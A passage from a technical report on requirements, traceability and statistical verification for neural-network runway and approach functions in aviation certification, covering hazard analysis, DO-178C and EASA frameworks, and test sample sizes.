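Researchers applied eight kinds of change, including frost, blur and brightness, to photographs with and without cars. They used a standard measure of image quality to score each change from 0 (invisible or an improvement) to 1. About 2,000 people saw images for a fifth of a second each and chose "car" or "not car". For frost, people's accuracy dropped significantly only above 0.84, which led to the requirement that a network's accuracy shall not decrease for frost up to 0.84. A second requirement, for consistency, is that the network must give the same answers as it did without frost, up to a frost score of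 0.91. Testers can check this without knowing the correct answers.

None of the 13 networks tested met the requirements with 95% confidence, although some came close. ResNet50's accuracy was 99.57% on the original images and 99.07% with frost.

The accuracy requirement only compares a network's accuracy before and after the images are altered. In one of the paper's examples, a network passes because it is right on a third of the images both before and after a change in brightness. The requirement therefore needs to be paired with an absolute accuracy limit. The thresholds also don't transfer well. For small, low-resolution pictures, the frost threshold was 0.61 instead of 0.84. A landing function would need its own experiment, with pilots, runway images and a more realistic viewing time than a fifth of a second.

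A human reference suits some requirements on the approach function better than others. Pilots can judge whether a runway is visible, but few could tell from a photograph that they are 7 m left of the centreline. Nor does the 10 m alert limit depend on what people can see. The comparison is therefore useful for availability:

- *Human reference.* In images within the operating conditions where at least nine out of ten pilots correctly mark the runway's near corners within two seconds, the function shall give a usable output at least 95% of the time.

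The figures are illustrative. A function can meet this requirement and still be wrong by 15 m, so the requirement can't replace the limit on misleading outputs.

### Failures without a fault

Some causes of failure involve no broken part and no bug. Boniol and colleagues call these algorithm-associated hazards, and include causes both inside the software, such as an unlucky random choice in RANSAC, and outside it, such as overexposure.

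These hazards depend on both the algorithm and the scene. For example, baggage carts that can cause errors in an odometer are mostly harmless to a network that detects runway corners. An engineer who replaces the algorithm therefore has to redo the hazard list, even if the cameras, aircraft and airports stay the same.

Salay and colleagues are less worried about this. They argue that faults in a learned component may be unusual, but they have the same effect as faults in ordinary software, an incorrect output for some input, so existing failure analysis applies. They are right about effects. An output of the approach function can be missing, late, wrong but withheld, or wrong and reported as usable, and a requirement can cover all four. But their argument does not extend to the causes, which the developer needs to understand to estimate how often each effect will occur.

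CV-HAZOP is the most systematic attempt to list the causes. It adapts Hazard and Operability Analysis (HAZOP), a method from the chemical industry in which experts combine each parameter of a system with "guide words" and ask what the combination could mean. Zendel and colleagues followed the flow of information from light sources, through the air and the objects in view, to the camera and the algorithm. Their 52 parameters and 17 guide words gave 884 combinations, from which they derived 947 meaningful entries in a year.

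| Parameter | Guide word | Meaning | Hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intensity of a light source | More | Brighter than expected | Overexposure |
| Texture of an object | No | The surface looks uniform | No reliable points to match |
| Positions of objects | Spatial periodic | Similar objects in a regular pattern | The software confuses one with another |

Experts use the list by discarding entries that don't apply and looking for the rest in their test data. For stereo vision, Zendel and colleagues kept 289 entries. KITTI, a popular dataset of street scenes, contained 76 of them, or 26%. Error rates in the areas marked as containing these hazards were 1.05 to 2.23 times those of the whole images, depending on the algorithm and dataset.

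The KITTI figures are less reliable than the others because the laser scanner that supplied the reference data also failed on many of the hazards, such as reflections and very dark surfaces. The scanner covered 46% of the pixels overall but only 37% in the hazardous areas. A reference that fails in the same conditions as the camera leaves out the cases the tester most needs, which is a good reason to use a satellite receiver as the reference for the approach function.

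The checklist can't be complete, and its authors don't consider it final. *Test data for dependable computer vision applications* reports over 1,000 entries, and the version that Hu and colleagues used in 2022 had 1,470.

The Good–Turing estimate gives a rough probability that the next test approach will reveal a cause missing from such a list. It divides the number of causes seen exactly once by the number of test approaches. Suppose that 10,000 approaches reveal 20 causes of large corner errors, three of them only once. The next approach then has about a 3 in 10,000 chance of revealing a new cause. If the developer reserves part of the integrity limit, 10⁻⁶ per approach, for errors from unlisted causes, the function's run-time checks may miss at most 0.33% of those errors. That limit is very hard to meet because nobody can test the checks against a cause that nobody has thought of.

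### A displaced threshold under snow

Some runways have a displaced threshold, meaning the landing area begins partway along the pavement, often because of trees or buildings under the approach. Aircraft may take off from the pavement before the threshold but may not land on it.

Suppose a runway is 45 m wide, with its threshold 300 m from the near end and another 2,500 m beyond the threshold. Snow covers half of the runway. The aircraft is on the centreline, 2 km from the threshold and 105 m up, exactly on a 3° path that for simplicity ends at the threshold. Another instrument supplies the aircraft's orientation, the camera has a focal length of 2,000 pixels, and the stated uncertainty is 1 pixel per corner. The residual test rejects sums above 37.8. The outcome depends on which parts of the runway the snow hides.

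| Snow hides | The network marks | Residual sum | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The left half of the width | The edge of the snow as the left edge | 177 | Rejected (14 m sideways error) |
| A quarter of the width along each edge | The clear strip as the runway | 177 | Rejected |
| Only the paint on the near half | The start of the pavement as the threshold | 11 | Accepted |

In the bottom row, thin snow hides the white markings but leaves the outline of the pavement visible. The solver estimates that the aircraft is 1.6 km from the threshold, which is about 390 m too close, and at a height of 99 m. The 3° path is at 84 m at that distance, so the function reports that the aircraft is 14 m too high when it is exactly on the path. An autopilot that corrected for this would descend below the path, towards the trees. The lateral error is zero, so the output satisfies every lateral requirement.

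Snow doesn't move a surveyed threshold, so the right answer is known as long as the requirement specifies the landing threshold rather than the start of the pavement. It is less clear whether the image is within the operating conditions. The approach function requires "clear markings", which probably excludes it. Cappi and colleagues' domain requires an airport "with a piano" (threshold markings), and this airport has one under the snow. The "optimal weather conditions" in *LARD 2.0* could include a sunny morning after a snowfall. Hazard lists can also miss the case. Boniol and colleagues list snow as a hazard that degrades the view through the air, but here the air is clear.

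Airports already report snow coverage for each third of a runway. The requirements can use this measurement, which doesn't depend on the camera, without a rule for recognising a threshold under snow.

- *Origin.* The function shall report position relative to the landing threshold currently in force, including any temporary change that the airport has announced.
- *Snow.* The function shall flag every output as "not usable" if the latest airport report shows snow, ice or slush on more than 10% of any third of the runway.
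- *Approach path.* Usable outputs shall meet a separate alert limit for height above or below the approach path, with its own protection level and probability from the hazard analysis.
- *Unreported snow.* In a named test set of runways with displaced thresholds and hidden markings, the function shall withhold at least 99% of outputs that exceed the approach-path limit.

The 10% and 99% figures are illustrative. The unreported-snow requirement is necessary because snow can fall after the airport has issued its report. It is also the hardest to meet, because the error passes the residual test, so the function has to detect the missing markings another way.

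## Tracing a requirement into a trained network

DO-178C requires engineers to record a link from each requirement to the code that implements it. This is easy for the approach function's delay requirement, which says the function must flag its output as "not usable" if it has no new position in time. The low-level requirement is to compare the image's time stamp with the clock, and a reviewer can check the few lines of C that do so by reading them. The accuracy requirement limits the lateral error to 3 m for at least 95% of usable outputs in each test group. Its trace ends at a neural network, which is a file of numbers, and a reviewer cannot check those by reading them.

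Even in GE's small runway alignment network, nobody can name the requirement that makes a particular weight 0.37 rather than 0.38. Paul and colleagues describe layers of 128, 16, 8 and 8 neurons, followed by two outputs, the sideways distance and the angle. If the 128 are the pixels of the 8-by-16 image, the network has 2,290 weights and biases. Nine of these affect only the angle, nine affect only the distance, and the other 2,272 affect both, but the high-level requirement covers only the angle. Networks for full-size images often have millions of weights.

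Reviewers of ordinary code look for lines that don't trace to any requirement, but in a network no individual weight traces to one. Structural coverage also loses its value, because the same multiplications and additions process every image. A single test image therefore runs almost every line of code and brings coverage close to 100%, but provides no evidence about other images.

Engineers cannot directly trace the detailed design that the machine produces back to what the function has to do, according to *ARP6983 / ED-324* (SAE International and EUROCAE, 2025), a set of slides from the committee drafting a standard for machine learning in aviation. (EUROCAE is RTCA's European counterpart.) In a conference paper for aviation authorities, EASA (2026) likewise warns that it may be difficult to describe a learned system's behaviour fully by passing requirements down from level to level.

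### From 3 metres to a fraction of a pixel

The trace still works above the network. The approach function's errors are largest at 4.8 km, where the function starts. If the errors follow a normal distribution, 95% are within 3 m when the standard deviation is 1.53 m. Three sources of error share this 1.53 m.

| Source | Allowance | Lateral error at 4.8 km |
|---|---|---|
| Camera orientation, including the mounting | 0.01° | 0.84 m |
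| Runway database | 0.3 m | 0.30 m |
| The two near corners in the image | 0.73 pixels each | 1.24 m |

The squares of independent errors add, so the total is 1.53 m. The engineer chooses the allowances for orientation and the database, and what remains is the allowance for the corners. The orientation allowance is very demanding, because an error of 0.1° would move the position by 8.4 m and violate the accuracy requirement even with a perfect network. If no affordable inertial unit is accurate to 0.01°, the engineer has to relax the 3 m limit at long range or start the function closer to the runway.

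The accuracy requirement then leads to four lower ones:

- *Network.* At 4.8 km, the horizontal error in each near corner shall have a standard deviation of at most 0.70 pixels.
- *Implementation.* On the aircraft's processor, the corners shall differ from those of the trained network by a standard deviation of at most 0.20 pixels.
- *Labels.* The surveyed runway corners that the developer uses to label training images shall be accurate to 0.3 m.
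- *Training images.* For each of the 18 test groups, the training set shall contain at least 2,000 images from at least 50 runways.

The 0.70 and 0.20 pixels combine to 0.73. The implementation needs its own share because developers often round a network's weights to make it run faster, which shifts its outputs slightly. Label errors matter because a 3 m error in a surveyed corner, about the size *LARD 2.0* reported, moves the label by 1.25 pixels at 4.8 km and 10 pixels at 0.6 km.

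An engineer can calculate that an error of 0.73 pixels in each corner produces a 1.24 m position error, but not that training on 2,000 images of 50 runways will keep the corner error to 0.70 pixels. The image and runway counts are guesses, and a training set could meet both and still produce a network with an error of 2 pixels. The engineer can record a link between the training-image requirement and the corner-error requirement, but only a test of the trained network can show that it meets the second.

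The links also help the team trace a failed test back to its cause. Suppose the function fails in the test group with an overcast sky, the farthest distance band and the aircraft well to the right. If the corners computed on the aircraft's processor match those from the trained network, the implementation is not the cause. If the labels are correct too, the team might check the training images and find that most of the images for that group came from two airports. It can add images and retrain, but retraining changes every weight, so the team has to repeat the tests for the other 17 groups. By contrast, a programmer who corrects one line of C can often use the trace to limit retesting.

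### Training data as the low-level requirements

The training data determine the weights, so one proposal is to treat the data as the missing level of requirements. Paul and colleagues, citing a 2024 FAA roadmap, liken low-level requirements to the algorithm that the network learns from its data. Their only low-level requirement is that the training data be augmented with altered copies of the images, to cover "all known non-adversarial" variations in the input that "can affect the output" of the network. "Non-adversarial" excludes changes that an attacker designs to fool the network. The augmentation is meant to prevent errors on images with noise, tilt or stretching that the network did not encounter in training.

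Testers could not verify this requirement as worded. A reviewer who has read the CV-HAZOP checklist knows of more variations than a developer who hasn't, so the same training set could pass one review and fail another. The requirement is also easier to meet the less the team knows. Finally, the team needs a trained network to find out which variations "can affect the output", but the requirement applies to the data used to train that network.

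The wording doesn't specify a quantity either. Ten variations at five strengths each could mean 50 altered images. Combining the variations two at a time gives 1,125 cases, and combining all ten gives almost 10 million.

Paul and colleagues call the requirement notional and leave its quality out of scope. A version that testers can check by counting would replace "all known" with a list:

- *Augmentation.* The developer shall keep a numbered list of image variations, each with five strengths. The training set shall contain at least 20 images for every combination of two variations and their strengths. The developer shall record a reason for omitting any CV-HAZOP entry, and shall reissue the list when tests or service reveal a new variation.

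With ten variations, this requires 22,500 images. Two reviewers could now agree on whether the data comply, though they might still disagree about whether the list of variations is long enough. But a network could meet this requirement and still misplace corners in every tilted image, as long as its training set contained enough tilted images. The data requirement therefore needs a matching requirement on the network's output.

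Researchers also disagree about which level of requirements the data belong to. In the runway sign project, Dmitriev and colleagues treat the datasets as high-level requirements and the trained network as the low-level requirements, so DO-178C's check of the low level against the high level means testing the network on images. If the data are the low-level requirements, as in the GE hierarchy, the same check means reviewing whether the images suit the function's purpose. The runway sign approach is more useful because it measures the network.

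### A learning process with its own requirements

EASA's approach is to add requirements on how the developer produces the network. Engineers often draw conventional development as a V, down from requirements to code and back up through the tests. In a joint project that reported in March 2020, EASA and Daedalean inserted a second V for learning and called the result the W-shaped process. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024) describes the steps. The table shows them applied to the accuracy requirement.

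| Step | What the team does for the approach function |
|---|---|
| Requirements management | Derives 0.73 pixels from 3 m |
| Data management | Collects and labels images, and divides them into training, validation and test sets |
| Learning process management | Chooses candidate networks, an error measure and a rule for selecting the best one |
| Model training | Trains the candidates and compares them on the validation images |
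| Learning process verification | Measures the selected network's error on the test images (at most 0.70 pixels) |
| Model implementation | Converts the network for the aircraft's processor |
| Inference model verification and integration | Checks that the conversion adds at most 0.20 pixels and that the network runs fast enough |
| Independent data and learning verification | Confirms that the data met their requirements and that the team used them correctly |
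| Requirements verification | Tests the whole function in metres |

Cima and colleagues warn that a team must carefully control any evaluation of several networks on the test images. If the team tries 50 networks and keeps the one with the best test result, that result will probably overstate the network's performance.

In this process, a requirement is traced to recorded decisions and measurements, not to weights. Dmitriev and colleagues compared EASA's 2023 guidance with DO-178C and found no EASA objectives for tracing low-level requirements, identifying derived ones or covering them with tests. EASA asks for different evidence instead. According to *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026), EASA's framework also provides only limited guidance on turning assumptions about a system's operation into requirements for the network and its data.

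The draft standard, numbered ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States, also concentrates on the learning process. It introduces the "machine learning constituent", which SAE International and EUROCAE define as one or more models together with the data processing they need to run. Conventional standards still apply outside the constituent. For the approach function, the engineers have to decide where to draw the constituent's boundary. If it contains only the network and the image cropping, its accuracy requirement is in pixels, and the solver remains conventional code with a normal trace. If it also contains the solver, its requirement is in metres, and testing it also covers the conversion from pixels.

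Aviation already uses evidence about the development process, but reviewers of conventional software can also read the code. If the images in the training, validation and test sets all show grass beside the runway, a team could follow every step of the W-shaped process and still train a network that locates the runway's edge by the grass. That network would pass its tests but fail at a desert airport, where the runway has no grass beside it.

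### The Overarching Properties

Paul and colleagues don't require a trace into the network. They argue instead that the component has three Overarching Properties, which Holloway defined in 2019:

- **Intent.** The written requirements are a correct and complete statement of what the component should do.
- **Correctness.** The component meets those requirements under foreseeable operating conditions.
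- **Innocuity.** Any part of the component that the requirements don't call for has no unacceptable effect.

The argument for each property rests on premises that need evidence. For Intent, the requirements must be correct, complete and verifiable, and the training data must suit the operating conditions and contain no incorrect or malicious samples. For Correctness, a separate activity uses its own data to check the trained network and then the version on the aircraft's processor. Paul and colleagues keep this data apart from the training data so that training and checking don't influence each other.

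Innocuity is the property for which tracing would normally provide the evidence. Engineers can't divide a network into parts that a requirement explains and parts that none does, so the argument considers the component's effects:

1. A safety assessment identifies every failure condition of the component, meaning any behaviour that could contribute to an unacceptable effect.
2. For each failure condition, there is a requirement that mitigates it, either on the component or on the equipment that receives its output.
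3. Therefore no part of the component can have an unacceptable effect.

The conclusion follows, but both premises are hard to establish. Paul and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can easily prove that an assessment has found every failure condition. Their definition helps somewhat, because it counts any harmful wrong output as a failure condition, whatever the cause. An engineer can then list "wrong position on an ordinary image" without knowing why it might happen, so most of the difficulty shifts to mitigation.

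Paul and colleagues accept that requirements on the component cannot control a network's errors on clear, ordinary images. They therefore rely on the flight management system to handle these errors, using its rule on disagreement among the three channels. For their argument, the requirement on that system only has to be sufficient, because engineers verify separately that the system meets it. But the rule as worded is not sufficient, because it misses cases in which two channels agree on the same wrong position. The second premise is therefore false, even though there is a requirement for the failure condition.

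An engineer can show this weakness by quantifying each error that the component passes on. If the approach function's network causes a lateral error above 10 m on 1 approach in 1,000, and the limit is 3.3 × 10⁻⁶ per approach, later checks may miss at most 0.33% of those errors.

- *Handover.* For each failure condition that the developer leaves to other equipment, the developer shall state which equipment must detect it, how often it will occur, and what share of cases the equipment may miss. The supplier of that equipment shall adopt these figures as requirements.

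The displaced threshold under thin snow shows how the three approaches differ. If the data are the requirements, a reviewer looks for such images in the training set and finds none, because nobody thought of them. The W-shaped process adds a check of the test images, but they come from the same description of the operating conditions and probably have the same gap. Under the Innocuity argument, the reviewer looks for equipment that would detect a position 390 m too close to the threshold. A comparison with satellite navigation would detect this error whatever its cause, but the safety case then depends on equipment that has to keep working when the network fails. The approaches can also be combined, since the W-shaped process would supply much of the evidence for Correctness.

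### The runway sign classifier at levels D and C

In two studies, researchers tried to satisfy the existing standards with a hypothetical runway sign reader. In *Toward Design Assurance of Machine-Learning Airborne Systems*, Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel wrote eight system requirements for the level D version and derived seven for the network. They generated 500 images with the FlightGear simulator, trained the network on 55% of them and kept 30% for tests. They added about 50 real images from sources such as cockpit videos on YouTube. The network scored above 99% on the combined test images, against a requirement of 95%.

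Level D has 11 development and verification objectives. The study left three of them (software architecture, loading the code and compatibility with the aircraft's computer) to conventional methods, and concluded that a developer could meet all 11. That is plausible, mainly because DO-178C does not require low-level requirements at level D, so requirements need not be traced into the network.

Even that upper part of the trace needs checking. The system had to recognise signs less than 75 m away, and the corresponding network requirement covers signs 10 to 30 pixels high. A sign that is 10 pixels high at 75 m is 30 pixels high at 25 m, so the network requirement doesn't cover that sign when it is closer than 25 m. The data requirements in the later level C study cover only 10 to 16 m. They include fog, although the system requirement specifies clear visibility.

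The network's required "precision" is also recall, because the formula divides correct detections by the number of real signs. A network that found every sign but also reported ten false ones in each image would score 100%. The researchers chose the numbers in the system requirements arbitrarily, but they did review the requirements for consistency. Mismatches like these can survive a review even when every requirement is linked to the one above it.

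Level C adds low-level requirements, traceability to those requirements, and structural coverage. Dmitriev and colleagues kept the first network and added a second with a different design, programming language and developer. They trained the second network on images from the X-Plane simulator. A monitor blocks the output when the two networks disagree. They also wrote a tool that links each image to the data requirements it covers. Those requirements list airports, weather, times of day, distances, camera heights and sideways offsets, giving 1,296 combinations. The original 500 FlightGear images can cover each condition separately, but at least 796 combinations have no image in that set.

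The study analyses 23 further objectives for level C.

| How the study handled them | Objectives |
|---|---|
| Met directly | 14 |
| Tested on the network model, not on the code for the aircraft | 4 |
| Justified by the two networks and the monitor | 5 |

The paper's detailed analysis uses the two networks and the monitor to justify only four objectives: identifying derived low-level requirements, tracing low-level requirements upward, covering them with tests, and covering the structure of the code. The fifth appears to be analyzing how parts of the code interact. The paper says traditional methods could handle this analysis, but the study did not carry it out.

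The study does not meet those four objectives for either network. It argues that each network needs only level D, where they don't apply, because the monitor catches each network's errors by comparing it with the other. This is an established technique, but it requires the two networks to err independently. They are trained on different images but share the same data requirements, so a condition missing from those requirements may well be missing from both training sets. The argument is reasonable for a system that warns a pilot or brakes a taxiing aircraft. Extending it to level B would first require measuring the errors the networks share.

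### Tracing through internal features

Another possibility is to find something between the requirement and the weights that a person can recognise. One candidate is the set of 512 internal patterns that Valentin and colleagues found in a landing network in their May 2026 study. Their analysis has five steps.

1. The network divides an image of 224 by 224 pixels into 256 squares and represents each square by 384 numbers.
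2. An algorithm finds the patterns, which it chooses so that a combination of only eight of them approximately reproduces the numbers for any square.
3. The researchers measure how often each pattern occurs in images from each of four sources, and divide the standard deviation of the four rates by their average. A pattern with rates of 9%, 10%, 10% and 11% scores 0.07. One with rates of 30%, 1%, 1% and 0% scores 1.6.
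4. They label the half of the patterns with the lower scores "content" and the other half "style".
5. They calculate how strongly the final stage, which has only about 1,500 weights, relies on each pattern.

Content patterns accounted for 82% of this reliance. In selected examples, they responded to threshold markings, tarmac edges and the horizon, while style patterns responded to textures and rendering artefacts.

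This could provide a partial trace. The approach function has to report position relative to the landing threshold. An engineer could link that requirement to the patterns that respond to threshold markings, and link those patterns to the output. The trace might also help detect unreported snow, because those patterns should be absent when snow hides the markings.

- *Threshold evidence.* The developer shall identify the internal patterns that respond to threshold markings. When these patterns are absent, the function shall flag its output as "not usable" in at least 99% of test images.

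The study does not yet support such a requirement. Valentin and colleagues leave for future work testing whether the corners move when a pattern is switched off, so a pattern may respond to the markings without contributing much to the answer. They also note that if all four sources show clear skies, a pattern that depends on clear skies would count as content. The patterns may change when the developer retrains the network, and the engineer would then have to repeat the trace.

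The 82% does not indicate accuracy either. A second version, trained without pretraining on a general image collection, relied on content patterns for 80%, a difference within the variation between training runs. But its median corner error was 3.2 pixels, compared with 1.9 for the first version. Even 1.9 pixels is probably too much for the approach function, since a standard deviation of 0.73 pixels in each direction gives a median error of about 0.86 pixels. This comparison is approximate because the study measures pixels in cropped and sometimes reduced images.

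The monitor built from these patterns also had a fairly easy test, because its "bad" images were crops with all four runway corners outside the frame. Its AUROC of 0.96 therefore measures how well it detects a missing runway and does not show whether it would detect a misplaced corner.

One requirement in the study has a clear trace because the choice of runway is an explicit input rather than something that has to be found in the network's weights. About 64% of the images come from airports with parallel runways, so the researchers paint a small square in the corner of the image to specify the runway (red for left, blue for right, green for centre). A tester can change the colour and check that the predicted corners move to the runway it specifies.

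### The rules in December 2026

ED-324 is not yet available to applicants. In early December 2026, the page of EUROCAE working group WG-114 still listed it as a draft with a target publication date of 31 December. The committee had earlier aimed for June 2026. A first SAE ballot, which ended in April 2025, produced about 1,800 comments. EUROCAE plans to publish the supporting information and worked use cases in mid-2027.

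The 2025 draft from SAE International and EUROCAE covers only networks that learn from labelled examples, do not change in service, and are at level C or below. If the first issue of the standard keeps that scope, it will exclude the approach function, because a hazardous failure condition normally requires level B. It will also exclude the GE runway alignment system, which is at level A.

EASA's rules are also unfinished. In November 2025 the agency published a proposal, NPA 2025-07, which it describes as detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the European Union's AI Act. Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, reported on 10 September that comments had closed in March and that EASA had not yet published its responses. A second proposal will apply the general framework to individual areas of aviation. Bailey (2025), in *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence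 Consultation*, reported that it was planned for 2026, but it had not been published by September.

EASA's technical guidance is further along. Since March 2024, its concept paper has covered systems that assist or cooperate with people. In June, EASA (2026) released a proposed third issue for comment, with responses due by 12 August. The proposal adds advanced automation, including operations with no human present. The concept paper anticipates future rules but is not a regulation.

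Paul and colleagues wrote in July 2026 that the FAA and NASA were considering the Overarching Properties as a basis for an alternative means of compliance. The FAA sponsored their report, but the report carries a notice that it is not FAA policy. The developer of a level B approach function in the United States would therefore have to propose its own method and persuade the authority to accept it.

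## Verifying the requirements by test and by proof

An authority will accept a new method only if it produces evidence that the finished function meets its requirements. Most of the approach function's requirements can be tested with a few hundred to a few thousand landings. The integrity requirement, however, limits violations to 3.3 × 10⁻⁶ per approach, so testing it directly takes about 900,000 approaches without a violation.

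### How many trials a requirement needs

If a function fails with probability *p* in each independent trial, it completes *n* trials without a failure with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. For 95% confidence, the tester makes *n* large enough that a function exactly at the limit would pass by luck at most 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, which gives n ≥ ln 20 / p ≈ 3 / p

Showing that a system meets a limit of 10⁻⁴ per hour therefore takes 30,000 hours without a failure, or 900,000 two-minute approaches. The integrity limit applies separately to sunny and overcast skies, so the total is 1.8 million approaches. Two of the researchers in Durand et al. worked at Xwing, whose cargo airline made more than 400 flights a week in 2023. At 400 landings a week, the 900,000 approaches for one sky condition would take 43 years.

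The rule can also reject functions that meet the requirement. A function that fails at a third of the permitted rate would average one failure in 900,000 approaches, and would pass with no failures only 37% of the time. To have a 90% chance of passing, a function needs a failure rate about 28 times lower than the limit. Allowing one failure in the test raises the number of approaches needed to 1.4 million.

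Looser requirements are far cheaper to test.

| Requirement | Independent trials |
|---|---|
| Stated uncertainty: 93% to 97% of errors within two standard deviations | 460 outputs per test group |
| Availability: enough usable outputs on 99% of approaches | 300 approaches |
| Residual test: rejects 99.6% of outputs with a large corner fault | 750 faults per distance band |
| Integrity: violations on at most 3.3 × 10⁻⁶ of approaches | 900,000 approaches per sky condition |

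If a function's true share is 95%, the share measured over 460 outputs has a 95% chance of falling between 93% and 97%. The other rows use the 3/p rule.

### Why images are not independent trials

Pai calculates a sample size for the network that detects No Entry signs. The network may miss a sign in at most 10% of test images, while the safety target tolerates a true miss rate of 12.4%. Pai takes half of the gap between them, 0.012, as the tolerance ε, and allows a probability δ of 0.001 that the measured rate is farther than ε from the true one. Hoeffding's inequality, which holds for any distribution of bounded errors, then gives

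n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²) = 7.60 / 0.000288, or 26,393 independent samples

Pai calls this a pessimistic bound. The normal approximation uses the miss rate, which is near 10%, and needs only about 6,800 samples. The bound grows with the inverse square of the margin of error. Measuring a probability to within 10⁻⁶ would take 3.8 trillion samples, so the bound is of no use for the integrity requirement.

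Whether the test images are independent matters more than the formula, because the sign detector sees 12 images of each sign. A set of 26,393 images could therefore come from only 2,200 encounters with signs. The actual safety requirement is to miss a sign with a probability below 2 × 10⁻⁴, and verifying it takes 15,000 encounters without a miss.

For the approach function, the 26,393 images come from only 11 landings, and errors tend to persist from one image to the next. Balduzzi, Ferrari Bravo and colleagues (2021) measured this effect in *Neural Network Based Runway Landing Guidance for General Aviation Autoland*, for the landing system that Daedalean tested with the FAA. Two errors had to be about 3 seconds apart to count as uncorrelated. At that spacing, only about 40 of the 2,400 outputs in a two-minute approach are independent. Sampling one output per second, as suggested earlier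 for covariance tests, would still count the same evidence about three times.

Forty independent outputs per approach is still a high estimate, because the calculation subtracts the average error of each approach before looking for correlation. It therefore ignores any error that lasts from start to finish, such as one from a wrong runway width. With 40 independent outputs per approach, the developer needs about 235 approaches to test the stated uncertainty in all 20 covariance test groups. If most of the error is constant within an approach, each approach supplies only one independent output, and the number rises to about 3,700, which is still feasible for a manufacturer.

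### Ways to reduce the number

A developer can avoid most of the 900,000 approaches, but each way of doing so replaces test evidence with an assumption.

| Method | Trials | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Test the whole function directly | 900,000 approaches | Test conditions match service |
| Test the network and its checks separately | 3,000 approaches and 910 inserted faults | Inserted faults resemble natural ones |
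| Simulate a known cause, such as glare | 182 approaches with glare | The simulation is realistic and the frequency of glare is known |
| Relax the limit to 10⁻² per hour | 9,000 approaches | A second instrument errs at most once in 100,000 hours, independently |

Testing the network and its checks separately splits the limit into two factors. If the network makes a large error on at most 1 approach in 1,000, and the checks miss at most 0.33% of those errors, the product is 3.3 × 10⁻⁶. Each factor is easy to test. However, the inserted faults may not resemble the network's real errors. The residual test will perform excellently when a tester moves one corner 15 pixels, but that result doesn't cover a network that confuses two runways, which moves all four corners together. Each test also has only 95% confidence, which guarantees only 90% confidence in the product.

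Redundancy reduces testing only if the developer can use the design to justify treating the components as independent, for example because one instrument uses light and the other radio, or can provoke errors artificially. In ONERA's taxiing example, two vision components each have an error limit of 10⁻⁴ per hour, and the failure condition has a limit of 10⁻⁷ per hour. Testing the pair directly would take 30 million hours. The developer could instead show that at most one in 1,000 of the first component's errors coincides with an error in the second, which requires observing 3,000 errors. But if those errors occur once in 10,000 hours, collecting 3,000 of them also takes 30 million hours.

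The target can also be looser because of how the aircraft uses the function. Balduzzi and colleagues assigned the same landing guidance software to level C when it assists a pilot and level A when it flies the aircraft alone. The argument for the looser target depends on the pilot noticing the error in time.

Rare-event simulation concentrates the tests on conditions where failure is likely, then weights each result by how often the condition occurs:

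P(failure) = Σ P(condition) · P(failure in that condition)

If glare occurs on 1 approach in 10,000 and is allotted half of the integrity limit, 182 simulated approaches with glare provide as much evidence about its effect as 1.8 million approaches sampled at random. Durand and colleagues used Bayesian safety validation, an algorithm that chooses which conditions to test, on a runway detector with a failure limit of 10⁻⁴ per approach. The algorithm tests the detector at a few combinations of distance and glide slope, fits a smooth map of where the detector fails, and uses the map to choose the next combination. They stopped it after 33 iterations to illustrate a failed verification. The estimated failure probability was 5.8 × 10⁻³, 58 times the limit, and they suggested switching the detector on only within 2 nautical miles of the runway.

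This is an efficient way to find weak regions, but the result is not really a probability of failure per approach. The algorithm samples one distance at a time, whereas an aircraft passes through a range of distances on each approach. Under the assumed distribution of distances, a detector that failed on every image beyond 3 nautical miles would have a failure probability of 3.8%, even though it would fail during every approach that started farther out. The map can also miss failures confined to a small region, and its two dimensions exclude light, weather and markings.

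Recording images on aircraft already in service may be the most practical way to collect approaches. The function can run without controlling the aircraft, and a fleet with 5,000 suitable landings a day would supply 900,000 in six months. The developer can also replay the recordings through a retrained network instead of collecting approaches again from zero. After several rounds of retraining and replay, though, the recordings have influenced the design and are no longer an independent test.

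### Reference truth and separation from training

All these numbers are valid only if the tester knows the true position. If the reference is ordinary GPS, with 95% of its errors below 10 m, even a perfect camera function would be within 3 m of the reference only 45% of the time and would fail the 95% accuracy requirement. The corrected receiver specified for the approach function adds almost nothing to the measured errors.

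Many vision tests use human labels instead. Trained annotators marked the runway in more than 200,000 real images for Daedalean, taking roughly 20 seconds per image. The development team then inspected a random sample from each batch, and could accept or reject the whole batch but not correct individual labels. This rule is sensible because correcting only the mistakes in the sample would leave the others in place. Some of the network's largest apparent errors turned out to be labelling errors. A consistent labelling mistake is more dangerous because the network can learn it, and a test against labels with the same mistake will not reveal this.

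Labels also record only where the runway is in the image. A system whose camera has slipped in its mounting could pass a test against perfect labels and still report wrong positions. Verifying the accuracy, covariance and integrity requirements therefore requires a reference independent of the camera.

Results depend heavily on how separate the validation images are from the training data. Balduzzi and colleagues evaluated a network on several sets of validation images partway through training. The table shows the errors in one of its outputs, the distance in the image between the runway's vanishing point and its threshold.

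| Validation images | Median error | 95% of errors below | Within one stated standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random images left out of training | 1.6 pixels | 18.3 pixels | 76% |
| A new approach to a known runway (Brno) | 5.8 pixels | 51.6 pixels | 28% |
| Runways absent from training | 17.3 pixels | 312.5 pixels | 27% |

The random images could come from a fraction of a second before or after a training image, so they mostly tested memorization. On unfamiliar runways, the median error was 11 times as large. The stated uncertainty was also too small, since a correct Gaussian standard deviation would cover 68% of errors. The Brno result shows that separating training and test runways is not enough, because uncertainty can be understated just as badly on a new approach to a familiar runway.

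Because the system was still in design, Balduzzi and colleagues used the validation images instead of collecting a separate test set. They calculated the guarantees that a million test images would support, but left out one runway because its errors were noticeably biased. Excluding it is reasonable in a worked example, but in a certification test it would remove the evidence most likely to show a failure. They estimated that a million images would require 46 hours of flight with a runway in view and about six weeks' work by 20 annotators. That flight time amounts to only about 1,400 two-minute approaches. Even if none of them failed, they would only show that the failure probability is below 0.2% per approach, a bound more than 600 times the integrity limit.

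Durand and colleagues have a stricter procedure. No landing sequence appears in both the development and the certification data, and a separate team keeps the certification images from the developers, who receive only results and general descriptions of failures. Their certification set had 3,488 real images from nine flights. If each flight contained one landing, nine successes would show only that the failure probability is below 28%.

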